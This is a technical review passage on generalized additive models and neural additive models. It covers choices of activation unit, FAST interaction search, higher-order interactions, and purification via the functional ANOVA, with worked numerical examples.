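Agarwal and colleagues got mixed results with ExU units. The units helped most on the fraud data, where the NAM reached an AUC of 0.980 with them and about 0.974 with standard units. But the team chose ReLU networks for three of their five datasets and gave no firm advice on which to use. Radenovic and colleagues later tried both on a wider range of data, and the three-layer ReLU network was the best NAM in most of their experiments.

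Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, repeated the toy test and found that a single ExU network fitted poorly for negative inputs. The slope e^w is always positive, so an ExU with a ReLU responds only to inputs above its b. If few units have a negative b, hardly any are active for inputs below zero, and training can't adjust the inactive ones. The problem went away when they trained many networks jointly on the same feature. They also proposed replacing ExU with ExpDive, whose slope, e^w − e^(−w), can be negative.

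On real data, ExpDive did little better than ExU. In Kim and colleagues' extension of the NAM, ExpDive had an AUC of 0.780 on FICO against 0.776 for ExU, and 0.975 against 0.973 on the fraud data. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Their version with two-feature terms and ordinary leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of zeroing them, reached 0.782 and 0.981 in the paper's main experiments. This suggests that neither special unit was needed on these datasets.

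The best evidence for ExU units comes from Helmersson and colleagues. Replacing their ExU layer with an ordinary linear one multiplied the error in the recovered curves by 3 to 8 across four simulations, more than any other change they tried. They rescaled every input to the range 0 to 1 and drew the starting values of b from the same range, so every part of the range had units from the start. This avoids the weakness that Kim and colleagues found. Helmersson's group also replaced the capped ReLU with a smooth function called Mish, and going back to a non-smooth one multiplied the error by 1.7 to 3. Neither dropout nor the output penalty gave consistent gains, so they relied mainly on weight decay.

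This study doesn't test the original NAM directly. Its terms are surfaces over exposure and time, its simulated true functions contain a lot of local detail, and the rest of its model was designed around ExU units. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. ExU units help when accuracy depends on fine detail in a curve and the inputs are scaled to match b. On ordinary tabular benchmarks, a ReLU network usually does as well and needs less care.

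Changing the unit can also affect accuracy more than the intensive-care comparison suggests. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) compares several feature networks on MIMIC-III, a later collection of hospital records. A single layer of 64 ReLU units had an AUC of 0.790, about the same as the three-layer network's 0.789. Replacing the ReLU with GELU, a smoothed version of it, lowered the AUC to 0.775. But the same GELU network reached 0.796, the best result, when trained with a Bayesian method, so the way a model is kept smooth can matter as much as the unit.

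Some researchers avoid the choice of unit. Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023), in *Structural Neural Additive Models*, replace each feature network with a spline whose knots, the points where its pieces join, can move during training. The whole model needs only a few hundred adjustable numbers, and the knots can gather around a jump. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, build every curve from 100 fixed cosine waves and train only their weights. For regression and yes-or-no outcomes, the training problem then has no false minima to get stuck in, so the random starting weights no longer matter. The modeller still has to decide how smooth each curve can be, by choosing a width for each feature that determines how quickly its curve can change.

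### What one network per feature leaves out

The original NAM has no pairwise terms. Agarwal and colleagues left them out to keep the paper focused, and note that they would be easy to add. Without them, a NAM can miss an effect completely. If a drug lowers the risk for half the patients and raises it by the same amount for the other half, depending on a second feature, the best single curve for the dose is flat and the chart shows no effect. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) includes a simulation of this general kind, in which a plain NAM learned a nearly straight line and missed the interaction.

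Adding a two-input network for each pair solves the problem only when there are few features. With 500 features there are 124,750 pairs, and with 5,000 there are about 12.5 million. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) leaves the all-pairs NAM out of its comparisons on datasets of that size because it takes too much computation. With this many features, a NAM with pairs needs a way to choose which pairs to include before or during training.

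## How are interacting pairs found, and how much do they add?

To find interacting pairs, EBMs and GAMI-Net both fit the single-feature curves first, then search the residuals for patterns that no such curve can remove. The four-case example left such a pattern, with residuals of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Adding a surface with those four values removes the residuals, so the model predicts 6, 8, 10 and 16 exactly.

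The outcomes' squared distances from their average of 10 add up to 56. The curve for x₁ contributes −3 or +3 in each of the four cases, which explains 4 × 9 = 36 of the 56. The curve for x₂ explains 4 × 4 = 16. The surface for the pair explains the remaining 4 × 1 = 4, about 7% of the total, which is all of the error that a GAM with only the two curves would make. These shares add up exactly only because each combination of values occurs once. In real data the features are usually correlated, and a surface may also hold part of a main effect until purification moves it back into the curves.

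An ordinary decision tree might never find this pair, because it grows one cut at a time and no single cut reduces these residuals. The pattern shows up only when both cuts are in place. Lou and colleagues point out that this is normal once the curves are fully trained, because by then no cut on a single feature can help.

### How FAST scores a pair

A model with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 4,950 for 100 features. A thorough search fits a surface to the residuals for every pair, adds the best one, refits the whole model, and repeats until accuracy stops improving. With 100 features, that means fitting thousands of surfaces for each pair added. Lou and colleagues proposed a shortcut called FAST, which replaces each surface with a crude one that cuts each feature once and has one number in each of the four resulting quadrants.

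FAST first sorts each feature's values into a few bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Lou and colleagues used eight. One pass through the data then fills an 8 × 8 grid of the pair's bins, where each cell holds the number of cases that fall in it and the sum of their residuals.

Eight bins allow seven cuts on each feature, and so 49 ways to divide the grid into quadrants. To avoid adding up the cells afresh each time, FAST uses cumulative sums. If A(i, j) is the sum of the residuals in the first i rows and first j columns, then

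A(i, j) = A(i − 1, j) + the first j cells of row i

and the other three quadrants follow by subtraction. Let R be the total for the first i rows, C the total for the first j columns, and T the total for the whole grid. The other quadrants then sum to R − A, C − A and T − R − C + A. The same trick gives the number of cases in each quadrant.

The best single number for a quadrant is its average residual, S/n, where S is the quadrant's sum and n its number of cases. With those four averages as predictions, the squared error that remains is

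Σ r² − Σ S²/n

where the first sum runs over all the residuals r and the second over the four quadrants. The first sum is the same for every pair, so FAST only has to compute the second. It keeps the best of the 49 divisions and ranks the pairs by the error that remains.

In the four-case example, each quadrant holds one case, so Σ S²/n is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and no error remains. R, C and T are all zero because the curves have already removed everything that one feature can explain. A is +1, so the other three quadrants must be −1, −1 and +1. If training had stopped too early, the residuals would still contain part of a main effect, and FAST would count it as evidence of an interaction.

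For each pair, FAST makes one pass through the data and does a few operations per grid cell. On 10,000 artificial cases with ten features, it ranked all 45 pairs in under a second, or about ten seconds including training the curves. Lou and colleagues compared it with two other accurate methods. One fits a model with every pair in it and tests each pair for statistical significance. The other, Grove, compares models that are allowed to use a given pair with models that are not. Both took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as FAST, and Grove needed almost a week.

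After ranking the pairs, Lou and colleagues freeze the single-feature curves and boost surfaces for the top pairs on the residuals. Each small tree cuts one feature once and then cuts the other feature separately on each side of that cut, and the search considers all three cuts together. GAMI-Net also ranks pairs with FAST, but only considers pairs in which at least one feature has a main effect.

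### What FAST can miss

The artificial data in the speed test came from a formula with 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked 10 of them at the top but put a false pair above the 11th, which was very weak. The two slower methods ranked all 11 correctly.

Weak interactions become harder to detect as the number of candidate pairs grows. Lou and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one. With ten features and a million rows, FAST usually scored 1. With 100 features, it needed about a million rows to score above 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer rows than pairs. Most tabular datasets with 100 features have far fewer than a million rows, so the pairs FAST selects from them probably include false ones and leave out real ones.

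FAST can also miss a strong interaction if its shape doesn't suit one cut per feature. Suppose the residuals alternate between +1 and −1 in a four-by-four checkerboard, with one case in each square. A full surface could remove all 16 units of squared error, but the best pair of cuts removes only about 1.8. A simple two-by-two pattern with residuals a third as large would get the same score. More bins don't help, because FAST still makes only one cut per feature. Lou and colleagues found that about eight bins worked best on their test problems. Fewer bins hid some interactions, and more bins made noise look like interactions.

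Because FAST scores each pair separately, correlated features also cause false positives. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ closely follows x₁, then x₆ will also seem to interact with x₂. Lou and colleagues tested this by giving x₁ and x₆ a correlation of 0.5 or 0.95 and boosting surfaces for the top 20 pairs. FAST selected the false pair, but its importance shrank quickly during boosting because the true pair explained the same residuals better. This is a good reason to train with extra pairs and drop the least important ones afterwards.

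### How many pairs to include

FAST ranks pairs but doesn't set a cutoff. Even pure noise gives a pair a positive score, because four averages always fit the residuals slightly better than predicting zero does. The user has to choose the number of pairs or tune it on held-out data.

In Lou and colleagues' experiments, which included up to 1,000 pairs, the choice of pairs mattered more when the model could include only a small fraction of them. The Pole telecommunications dataset has roughly 1,200 possible pairs, so 1,000 is most of them. A GAM had an RMSE of 21.6 on Pole, which fell to 11.4 with 1,000 random pairs and 10.6 with the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest. Gisette has 5,000 features and about 12.5 million possible pairs. The GAM's error rate on Gisette was 3.95%, which fell to 3.53% with random pairs and 2.91% with FAST's, though results varied by about half a percentage point between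 runs.

To maximize accuracy, InterpretML's developers suggest about 3.5 pairs per feature for classification and 25 to 50 for regression, though they think the regression figure is usually too many to read. A dataset with 51 features has 25 possible pairs per feature, so for regression on 51 features or fewer, the most accurate setting is often to include every pair. In those cases, FAST is useful mainly for choosing a shorter list.

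### How much pairs add

How much pairs add depends almost entirely on the dataset. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) compared models with and without pairs on eight medium-sized datasets in *NODE-GAM*. They tested EBMs and their own restricted versions of NODE, which learn during training which features or pairs to use. They also tested three unrestricted models, which can combine all the features: NODE itself, a neural network made of soft decision trees; XGBoost, a package for gradient-boosted trees; and random forests, which average many large trees.

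| Dataset | Measure | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Best unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | RMSE | 100.0 | 50.1 | 36.2 (NODE) |
| Wine | RMSE | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 (random forest) |
| MIMIC-II | AUC | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.854 (random forest) |
| MIMIC-III | AUC | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.828 (NODE) |
| Support2 | AUC | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.827 (NODE) |
| Credit | AUC | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.981 (NODE) |
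| Churn | AUC | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.847 (XGBoost) |
| Income | AUC | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 (XGBoost) |

Bikeshare records how many bikes people rented each hour in Washington, D.C. The additive models without pairs all had an RMSE of about 100 on it, whether they used trees, splines or networks, and both models with pairs had about 50. The strongest interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days rentals peak around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when people commute, and on other days they peak between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. A single curve for the hour averages these two patterns, so it is wrong on both kinds of day. Leaving out pairs can distort other curves too. Without pairs, the temperature curves show rentals rising as the weather gets colder below about 11 °C, which is hard to believe. The version of NODE-GAM with pairs doesn't show this.

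Adding pairs made almost no difference on Churn and Income, and neither did using unrestricted models, so there was little interaction to find. Both families of model gained about 0.01 from pairs on the three hospital datasets. The EBM's gain is about three times the standard deviation between test splits on MIMIC-III, but only about equal to it on MIMIC-II and Support2.

Koike's 2026 experiments, with a more recent version of the EBM software, agree closely. Pairs cut the EBM's RMSE on Bikeshare from 99.8 to 49.4, but raised its AUC by only 0.001 on Adult, a census dataset, and by 0.002 on Diabetes. On California Housing the RMSE fell from 0.550 to 0.462, probably because a house's location depends on latitude and longitude together. The EBM used 65 of Bikeshare's 78 possible pairs. Koike's model reached an RMSE of 66.0 there with 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most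 two features. It therefore got about two-thirds of the gain from far fewer charts.

### Taking interactions from a foundation model

A newer approach extracts the interactions used by a model that already handles them well, such as a tabular foundation model. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a large network trained in advance on many artificial tables. To predict on a new dataset, it takes the training rows as part of its input and needs no further training.

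*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TabDistill. It gives the dataset to TabPFN and uses SPEX to examine the predictions row by row. For each row, SPEX hides many combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and looks for a short list of feature groups that accounts for the changes. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. The EBM trains its own curves and surfaces for them, so the finished model does not include TabPFN.

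Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, allowing the EBM between one and eight interactions. They compared TabDistill with FAST, with RuleFit (which takes interactions from the rules in a random forest) and with six variants of TabDistill that score interactions differently, and ranked all nine methods on each dataset. With one interaction, TabDistill's average rank for absolute error on the regression tasks was 1.82, against 3.56 for FAST. With eight, the ranks were closer, at 4.23 and 4.91. For classification, TabDistill ranked better than FAST on accuracy at every number of interactions, but FAST ranked better on AUC at five and six.

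The comparison favours TabDistill in one respect, because it can choose groups of three features while FAST can choose only pairs. Groups of three hold more information and are harder to read, but each counts as one interaction, just as a pair does. The search is also easy on these datasets, since nine features make only 36 pairs. Still, FAST seems to be unstable on samples this small. When Jia and colleagues ran it on 400 rows and again on 500, only about 60% of its eight chosen interactions were the same, compared with 75% for TabDistill.

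The gains can also be small, which ranks don't show. On 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500 cars, an EBM with ten interactions predicted the price with an average error of 536 when TabDistill chose the interactions and 540 when FAST did. The RMSE was 3% lower with TabDistill, at 714 against 735. TabDistill takes much more computation, because SPEX has to query the foundation model many times for every row. TabDistill can also pass on the foundation model's mistakes.

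TabDistill finds interactions of three or more features. Of the ten it chose for the Fiat data, four have three features and one has four (the car's model, its age, latitude and longitude), although Jia and colleagues give three as the maximum in their settings. For one of the groups of three, the car's model, latitude and longitude, they compared median prices in four areas of the map. For non-sport models, moving from west to east raises the median price by $410 in the north and lowers it by $100 in the south, a difference of $510. For sport models, it lowers the price by $200 in the north and $100 in the south, a difference of −$100. If the three features had no joint interaction, those two differences would be equal. These are raw medians, though, so the gap could partly reflect the ages of the cars on sale in each area.

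### Three features or more

A search for pairs can miss a three-feature interaction entirely. Suppose three features are each −1 or +1, every combination is equally common, and the outcome is the product of all three. For any two of the features, the outcome averages zero in all four quadrants, so FAST gives every pair a score of zero and a GA²M predicts zero for every case.

Searching triples directly is possible but takes a lot of computation, since 100 features form 161,700 triples. According to the 2025 review *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, most models stop at pairs because adding higher-order interactions increases the number of terms and makes the model harder to read. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a spline model with every pair and found that adding triples took too much computation and made no significant difference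 in their first experiments.

EBM software can include triples if the user asks for them. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* trains an EBM on Adult, adds the ten best pairs, and then adds the ten best triples found in the remaining error. The log-loss (average cross-entropy, lower is better) falls from 0.2723 to 0.2718 with the pairs and to 0.2715 with the triples. The gain from the triples hardly justifies ten more charts.

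The best evidence that higher-order terms sometimes matter is in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026). The paper's model, MJBoost, adds one unit in each boosting round. A unit passes each of up to 12 features through a separate curve, adds the results, and passes the sum through one more curve. The features interact if that last curve isn't a straight line; an exponential, for example, turns the sum into a product. After training, an exact calculation splits the model into main effects, pair surfaces and a remainder containing all interactions among three or more features.

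On artificial data in which the outcome was an exponential function of three features combined, MJBoost's error was 0.017 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.206 for the EBM and 0.185 for MJBoost without its remainder. On 35 real regression tasks, MJBoost had a significantly lower RMSE than an EBM with default settings on 21 and a higher one on 2. On 32 binary classification tasks, the two were about equal.

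In the regression models, the remainder accounted for a median of only 0.8% of the variance of the predictions across tasks. Deleting it raised the RMSE by a median of 4.1%, and by between 252% and 1,981% on four tasks, including predicting the frame rate of computer games from the hardware. A small share of variance can matter this much when a model is otherwise very accurate. Losing another 0.8% of the variance raises the RMSE by about 4% if the model already leaves 10% unexplained, but triples it if the model leaves only 0.1% unexplained.

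Deleting the remainder exaggerates its value, however, because a model trained without higher-order terms can partly make up for them. On a dataset of noise from aircraft wing sections, removing the remainder from the full MJBoost raised its RMSE from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, but an EBM, which is trained without higher-order terms, reached 1.55. Cheon and colleagues ran a fairer test on the seven datasets they had used to design the method, retraining MJBoost with at most two features per unit. The RMSE rose by 16% on average, with increases of 65% on the wing data, 32% on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, and only 2% to 5% on four of the others.

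Terms with three or more features are hard to show because a flat chart has no axis left for the third feature. With eight bins per feature, a three-feature term has 512 cells, which would leave about three cars per cell in the Fiat data. InterpretML omits these terms from its charts of the whole model but still gives their exact contribution for any single case. For three features, *Function Trees* (2024) suggests a series of heat maps of two of them, each with the third held at a different value. For four or more, it suggests comparing models with and without the term.

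When three features interact, the interaction between any two of them depends on the third, so a heat map of two can only show an average. In the Fiat data, a single map of price by location would blend the patterns for sport and non-sport models and might be accurate for neither.

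## Why can one model be drawn as several contradictory sets of charts?

One GA²M can have many sets of charts because a surface for two features can represent anything that a curve for one of them can. Suppose someone raises the age curve by 0.5 at age 70 and lowers the surface for age and blood pressure by 0.5 at age 70, for every blood pressure. The changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same, but the age chart now shows a higher risk at 70. Centring doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the average of each chart, not its shape.

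### Three versions of one function

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) draws a single function of two yes-or-no features in four ways that look contradictory. A simple case is logical AND, which returns 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The table gives three versions of it.

| Version | Intercept | Each feature's curve, at 0 and at 1 | Surface if both are 0 | Surface if only one is 1 | Surface if both are 1 |
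|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0, +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Every row of the table gives the same four predictions. A reader of version A would conclude that neither feature has any effect alone. In version B, each feature seems to raise the prediction by 1, and the surface subtracts 1 whenever at least one feature is present. In version C, each feature raises the prediction by 0.5, and the surface adds another 0.25 when the features match.

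The surface in version B is the operation OR with a minus sign. AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction, but both reduce to the same pattern. If m is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ, then

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25m

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25m

The main effects are identical, and only the intercept and the sign of m differ.

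Numerical features have the same problem. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a neural model with interactions among several features, gives this example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The main effect of x₁ rises on the left-hand side and falls on the right-hand side.

In ordinary regression with a product term, a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, the coefficient b is the slope of x₁ when x₂ is 0, so it depends on where x₂ has its zero. Measuring x₂ from β instead changes the slope to b + dβ but leaves the predictions the same. Shifting both features can remove the main effects entirely, since x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second.

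### The functional ANOVA condition

To compare charts, people need a rule that picks one set for each model. The usual rule comes from the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a way of splitting a function into main effects and interactions. Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for independent variables, and Stone and Hooker later extended it to dependent ones.

The rule is that every slice of an interaction term must average to zero under a chosen data distribution. For a pair's table, let f(i, j) be the value in row i and column j, and w(i, j) the weight of that cell, such as its share of the cases. Then

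Σⱼ w(i, j) f(i, j) = 0 for every row i

Σᵢ w(i, j) f(i, j) = 0 for every column j

Each curve must be centred as well, using the same weights.

If a row's average is not zero, a function of the row's feature alone can explain part of the surface, and that part belongs in the feature's curve. When every row and column average is zero, the surface has no correlation with any function of either feature alone. Lengerich and colleagues call such a surface a pure interaction effect. The rule puts as much of the model as possible into the curves and minimizes the surface's variance. With equal weights, only version C above satisfies the rule.

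### Purifying a table step by step

Purification converts any version of a model into the one that meets this condition. For each row of a pair's table, the algorithm computes the weighted average, subtracts it from every cell in the row, and adds it to the row feature's curve at that row's value. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column average is zero. Then it moves the average of each curve into the intercept. Each subtraction is matched by an equal addition, so the predictions never change.

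Suppose a model of the four cases with outcomes 6, 8, 10 and 16 has an intercept of 10 and flat curves, and its surface contains all the deviations from 10. The surface's row averages are −3 for x₁ = 0 and +3 for x₁ = 1. After the algorithm removes them, the column averages are −2 for x₂ = 0 and +2 for x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Starting surface | After removing row averages | After removing column averages |
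|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | +6 | +3 | +1 |

The curves are now ∓3 and ∓2, the same as the EBM learned by boosting, and the surface is the pattern that its curves could not fit. The prediction for the last case is still 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16.

One pass was enough because the column step added 2 to one cell in each row and subtracted 2 from the other, so the row averages stayed at zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is always enough if the weights are equal along every row or along every column.

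Otherwise, removing the row averages can make the column averages nonzero again, and vice versa, so the steps have to be repeated. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ match in 80% of cases, so each matching cell has a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. The first row averages are −3.6 and +4.8. Removing them leaves column averages of ∓1.28, removing those leaves row averages of ±0.77, and the next column averages are ∓0.46. Repeating the steps until the averages reach zero gives an intercept of 10.6, the same two curves, and a surface of +0.4 where the features match and −1.6 where they differ.

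Lengerich and colleagues also give a proof that the remaining averages at least halve at every step. That can't be right for strongly correlated features, because in this example each step leaves 60% of the previous average. But the extra steps add little computation in practice, because almost all the movement in their tests on random tables happened in the first iteration, and a pair's table in an EBM has only a few thousand cells.

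When a model has terms with three or more features, the algorithm starts with the largest terms and works down. It moves the averages of three-feature terms into pairs, then the averages of pairs into curves. Purification is also linear, so purifying the average of an EBM's bagged copies gives the same charts as purifying each copy and then averaging, as long as the weights are the same.

### What purification changed on real data

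Lengerich and colleagues tested two kinds of model with pairwise interactions. XGBoost, with trees two splits deep, learns main effects and interactions together, while InterpretML's EBM fits its curves before its surfaces. As the researchers expected, purification changed the XGBoost charts more.

On California Housing, the XGBoost surface for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Los Angeles's latitude and San Francisco's longitude cross there, and the surface probably added up the high values for both. After purification, the high values in the ocean disappeared.

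On the MIMIC-III hospital records, purification barely changed the EBM's age curve but noticeably changed XGBoost's. It substantially changed the EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This feature appears in many pairs, and the pair surfaces had fitted part of its main effect even though the EBM fitted the curves first. One likely reason is that early stopping leaves a little of each main effect in the residuals, where the surfaces can fit it.

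Some of the purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Purification had not changed the predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the interaction surfaces, where it was harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that tree-based models tend to learn noisy interactions and might predict better if those interactions were more strongly limited.

On COMPAS, XGBoost trees with a single split gave many features the opposite sign from the one they had in the GAMs and in the purified models with pairs. Unpurified surfaces can't be the cause, because a model made of single splits has no surfaces.

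Purification can also change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Wright, Ziegler and König simulated five kinds of genetic effect and found that random forests were poor at detecting interactions. In one simulation, the outcome rose by 1 only if a person had both of two genetic variants. In another, each variant added 1 and having both added a further 1. After purification with equal weights, the interaction is equally strong in both, but the main effects are 0.5 per variant in the first and 1.5 in the second. Four of the five simulations had equally strong purified interactions and differed mainly in their main effects. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpret the result more favourably, concluding that the forests found interactions more easily between features with strong main effects.

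Purification doesn't determine which scale to use, though. Suppose two risk factors each double the odds of an illness, starting from a probability of 0.20. One factor raises the probability to 0.33, and both together raise it to 0.50. On the log-odds scale, the effects add up, so the factors don't interact. On the probability scale, the second factor adds more than the first, so they do. A surface in a model for a yes-or-no outcome shows interactions only on the log-odds scale.

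### Different weights, different curves

The functional ANOVA gives a single answer only after someone chooses the weights. In the four-case data, x₁ raises the prediction by 4 when x₂ is 0 and by 8 when x₂ is 1, and its curve can show only an average of the two. With equal weights, the average is 6 and the curve runs from −3 to +3. If x₂ were 1 in 90% of cases, whatever the value of x₁, the average would be 7.6 and the curve would run from −3.8 to +3.8. If x₂ were 1 in only 10% of cases, the curve would run from −2.2 to +2.2.

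Two hospitals using exactly the same model could draw different purified curves for it because they treat different patients. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) examines this kind of error.

Lengerich and colleagues compare three sets of weights. Uniform weights treat every cell equally, including cells for combinations that never occur, such as a house in the ocean. Empirical weights are the shares of training cases in each cell. They describe the data best, but a cell with no cases gets a weight of zero, so the condition puts no limit on the surface there. Laplace weights add the two, which gives every cell some weight. On COMPAS, the choice of weights considerably changed the strength of the main effects, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed any signs. On MIMIC-III, it changed the curve for blood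 urea nitrogen near 50. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true distribution of the data, which is rarely known.

The choice matters most when features are correlated. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction and both curves are flat. If their correlation is close to 1, x₂ is close to x₁ and the product is close to x₁², which a single curve can represent. With a correlation of ρ, the functional ANOVA gives each feature a U-shaped curve, ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (x² − 1), and leaves the surface with ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))² of the variance, which is 36% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 1% for 0.9. The general reason, according to *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026), is that correlated features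 share information, so either one alone explains part of the interaction.

*SCAN* instead uses weights that keep each feature's own distribution but treat the features as independent. With these weights, both curves for x₁x₂ stay flat even at a correlation of 0.9, and the surface contains the whole effect.

Weights that include the correlation bring the two curves as close as possible to the model's scores on real cases. A reader who ignores the surface then misses only 1% of the variance, compared with all of it under SCAN's weights. But the U-shaped curve for x₁ exists only because x₂ tends to change with x₁. If x₁ changed while x₂ stayed the same, the prediction would change in a straight line, so SCAN's flat curve is less likely to mislead someone who wants to know what x₁ does by itself.

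When two features are perfectly correlated, the data can't separate their interaction from their main effects. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, derive an exact formula for categorical features and show that the split between main effects and interactions is unique only if every combination of values can occur. Otherwise the analyst has to choose a split, and Ferrere and colleagues suggest preferring the simplest terms.

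Their formula also shows that, in a table with two rows and two columns, the size of each cell's purified value is inversely proportional to the cell's share of the cases, which is why the surface in the 80% example was −1.6 in the rare cells and +0.4 in the common ones. With correlated features, the strongest colours on a purified heat map may therefore appear where there is the least data.

The problem arises well before features are perfectly correlated. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) warns that as features become more correlated, interactions become harder to tell from simpler effects, and retraining a model may change which of the two it uses. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, prove that building blocks adapted to the data distribution give a unique and stable split for dependent features, but that distribution must be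 known or estimated.

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, points out that purification assumes a known distribution, which is very hard to estimate for many features at once. TreeHFD avoids this by estimating each tree's decomposition directly from the data. Purification is easier for an EBM limited to pairwise interactions, because each surface needs only a count of the cases in each cell of a two-way grid. But a 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 cells, and many of them will be empty in a dataset with a few thousand rows.

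### What the software does by default

Chang and colleagues purify NODE-GAM's effects automatically before drawing any chart, and GAMI-Net uses a penalty during training to keep its surfaces close to the functional ANOVA condition.

InterpretML doesn't seem to purify EBMs by default. Its published list of settings has no option for it. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the release notes up to July 2025 lists no change to this default, and neither do the notes in *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, from March 2026. A worked example from InterpretML also suggests that the scores aren't purified. It has four training cases, each alone in its row of the pair's table, with scores of 0.53, −0.84, −0.67 and 0.98. With empirical weights, each row's average is the score of its only case, so a purified table would have zeros in those cells.

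Users who want purified charts have to call a separate function, documented in InterpretML's *purify*. It takes a pair's table and a set of weights, and returns the purified table, the two curves it removed, and an intercept. Empirical weights are easy to get, because a fitted EBM stores the total weight of the training cases in each cell. Adding the removed curves to the model's single-feature curves takes more care, because a pair's table usually has wider bins than a single-feature curve.

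Purification matters most to people who edit their models. Deleting a surface that contains part of a main effect removes that part too, unless the user first purifies the model, which moves it into the curve. Flattening the curve for race after training, as Bosschieter and colleagues suggest, leaves part of the main effect of race in the model if a surface for race and age contains it. Purifying first would move that part into the curve, but the surface would still contain the interaction between race and age, so the user would have to delete the surface as well.

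## How does GAMI-Net choose, fit and separate its terms?

GAMI-Net trains its curves first, adds a short list of surfaces, and then retrains all the remaining terms. After each of the first two stages it deletes the terms that hardly help, so a finished model may leave out some features. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, address the problem of interchangeable charts during training by adding a penalty that discourages a surface from taking over part of a curve, whereas an EBM user has to purify the model afterwards.

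By default, each curve and each surface has its own network with five layers of 40 ReLU units. That gives 6,681 parameters per curve and 6,721 per surface, about as many as each three-layer network in a NAM has. A categorical feature doesn't need a network for its curve, only one parameter per category.

### Three stages

In the first stage, all the single-feature networks train together, as in a NAM, while the surfaces stay at zero. Training stops early if the error on a held-out 20% of the data hasn't improved for 50 passes. The algorithm then centres the curves and prunes them.

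In the second stage, the curves stay fixed. FAST ranks the candidate pairs by how well they explain the residuals, and the algorithm trains surfaces for the best 20 together. It then centres and prunes the surfaces as it did the curves.

In the third stage, all the surviving networks train together for up to 500 more passes. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for this. Deleting a term leaves the others slightly wrong, because they learned their shapes while it was there. The surfaces also had to fit around fixed curves, which may have limited their accuracy. An EBM has no such stage by default.

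### Pruning by validation loss

To decide which terms to keep, the algorithm measures the importance of each one by its variance over the n training cases:

D(hⱼ) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ hⱼ(xⱼ)²

Here hⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The curve is already centred, so its average square is its variance. The formula for a surface is the same. The algorithm starts from the intercept alone, adds the curves back in order of importance, and records the error on the held-out cases after each addition. It doesn't retrain anything, so this takes little time.

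Suppose the held-out error is 10.0 with the intercept alone, then 6.0, 4.5, 4.03, 4.00 and 4.02 as the algorithm adds back five curves one at a time. The lowest error is 4.00, with four curves. Yang and colleagues allow a tolerance of 1%, so any error up to 4.04 is acceptable, and the algorithm keeps three curves, the smallest number that meets this limit.

The tolerance is a share of the remaining error, so the algorithm can remove more when the data are noisy. If the features are unrelated, removing a curve raises the squared error by roughly the curve's variance. The algorithm can therefore drop a set of weak curves whose variances add up to 0.04 when the remaining error is 4, or to 4 when the remaining error is 400.

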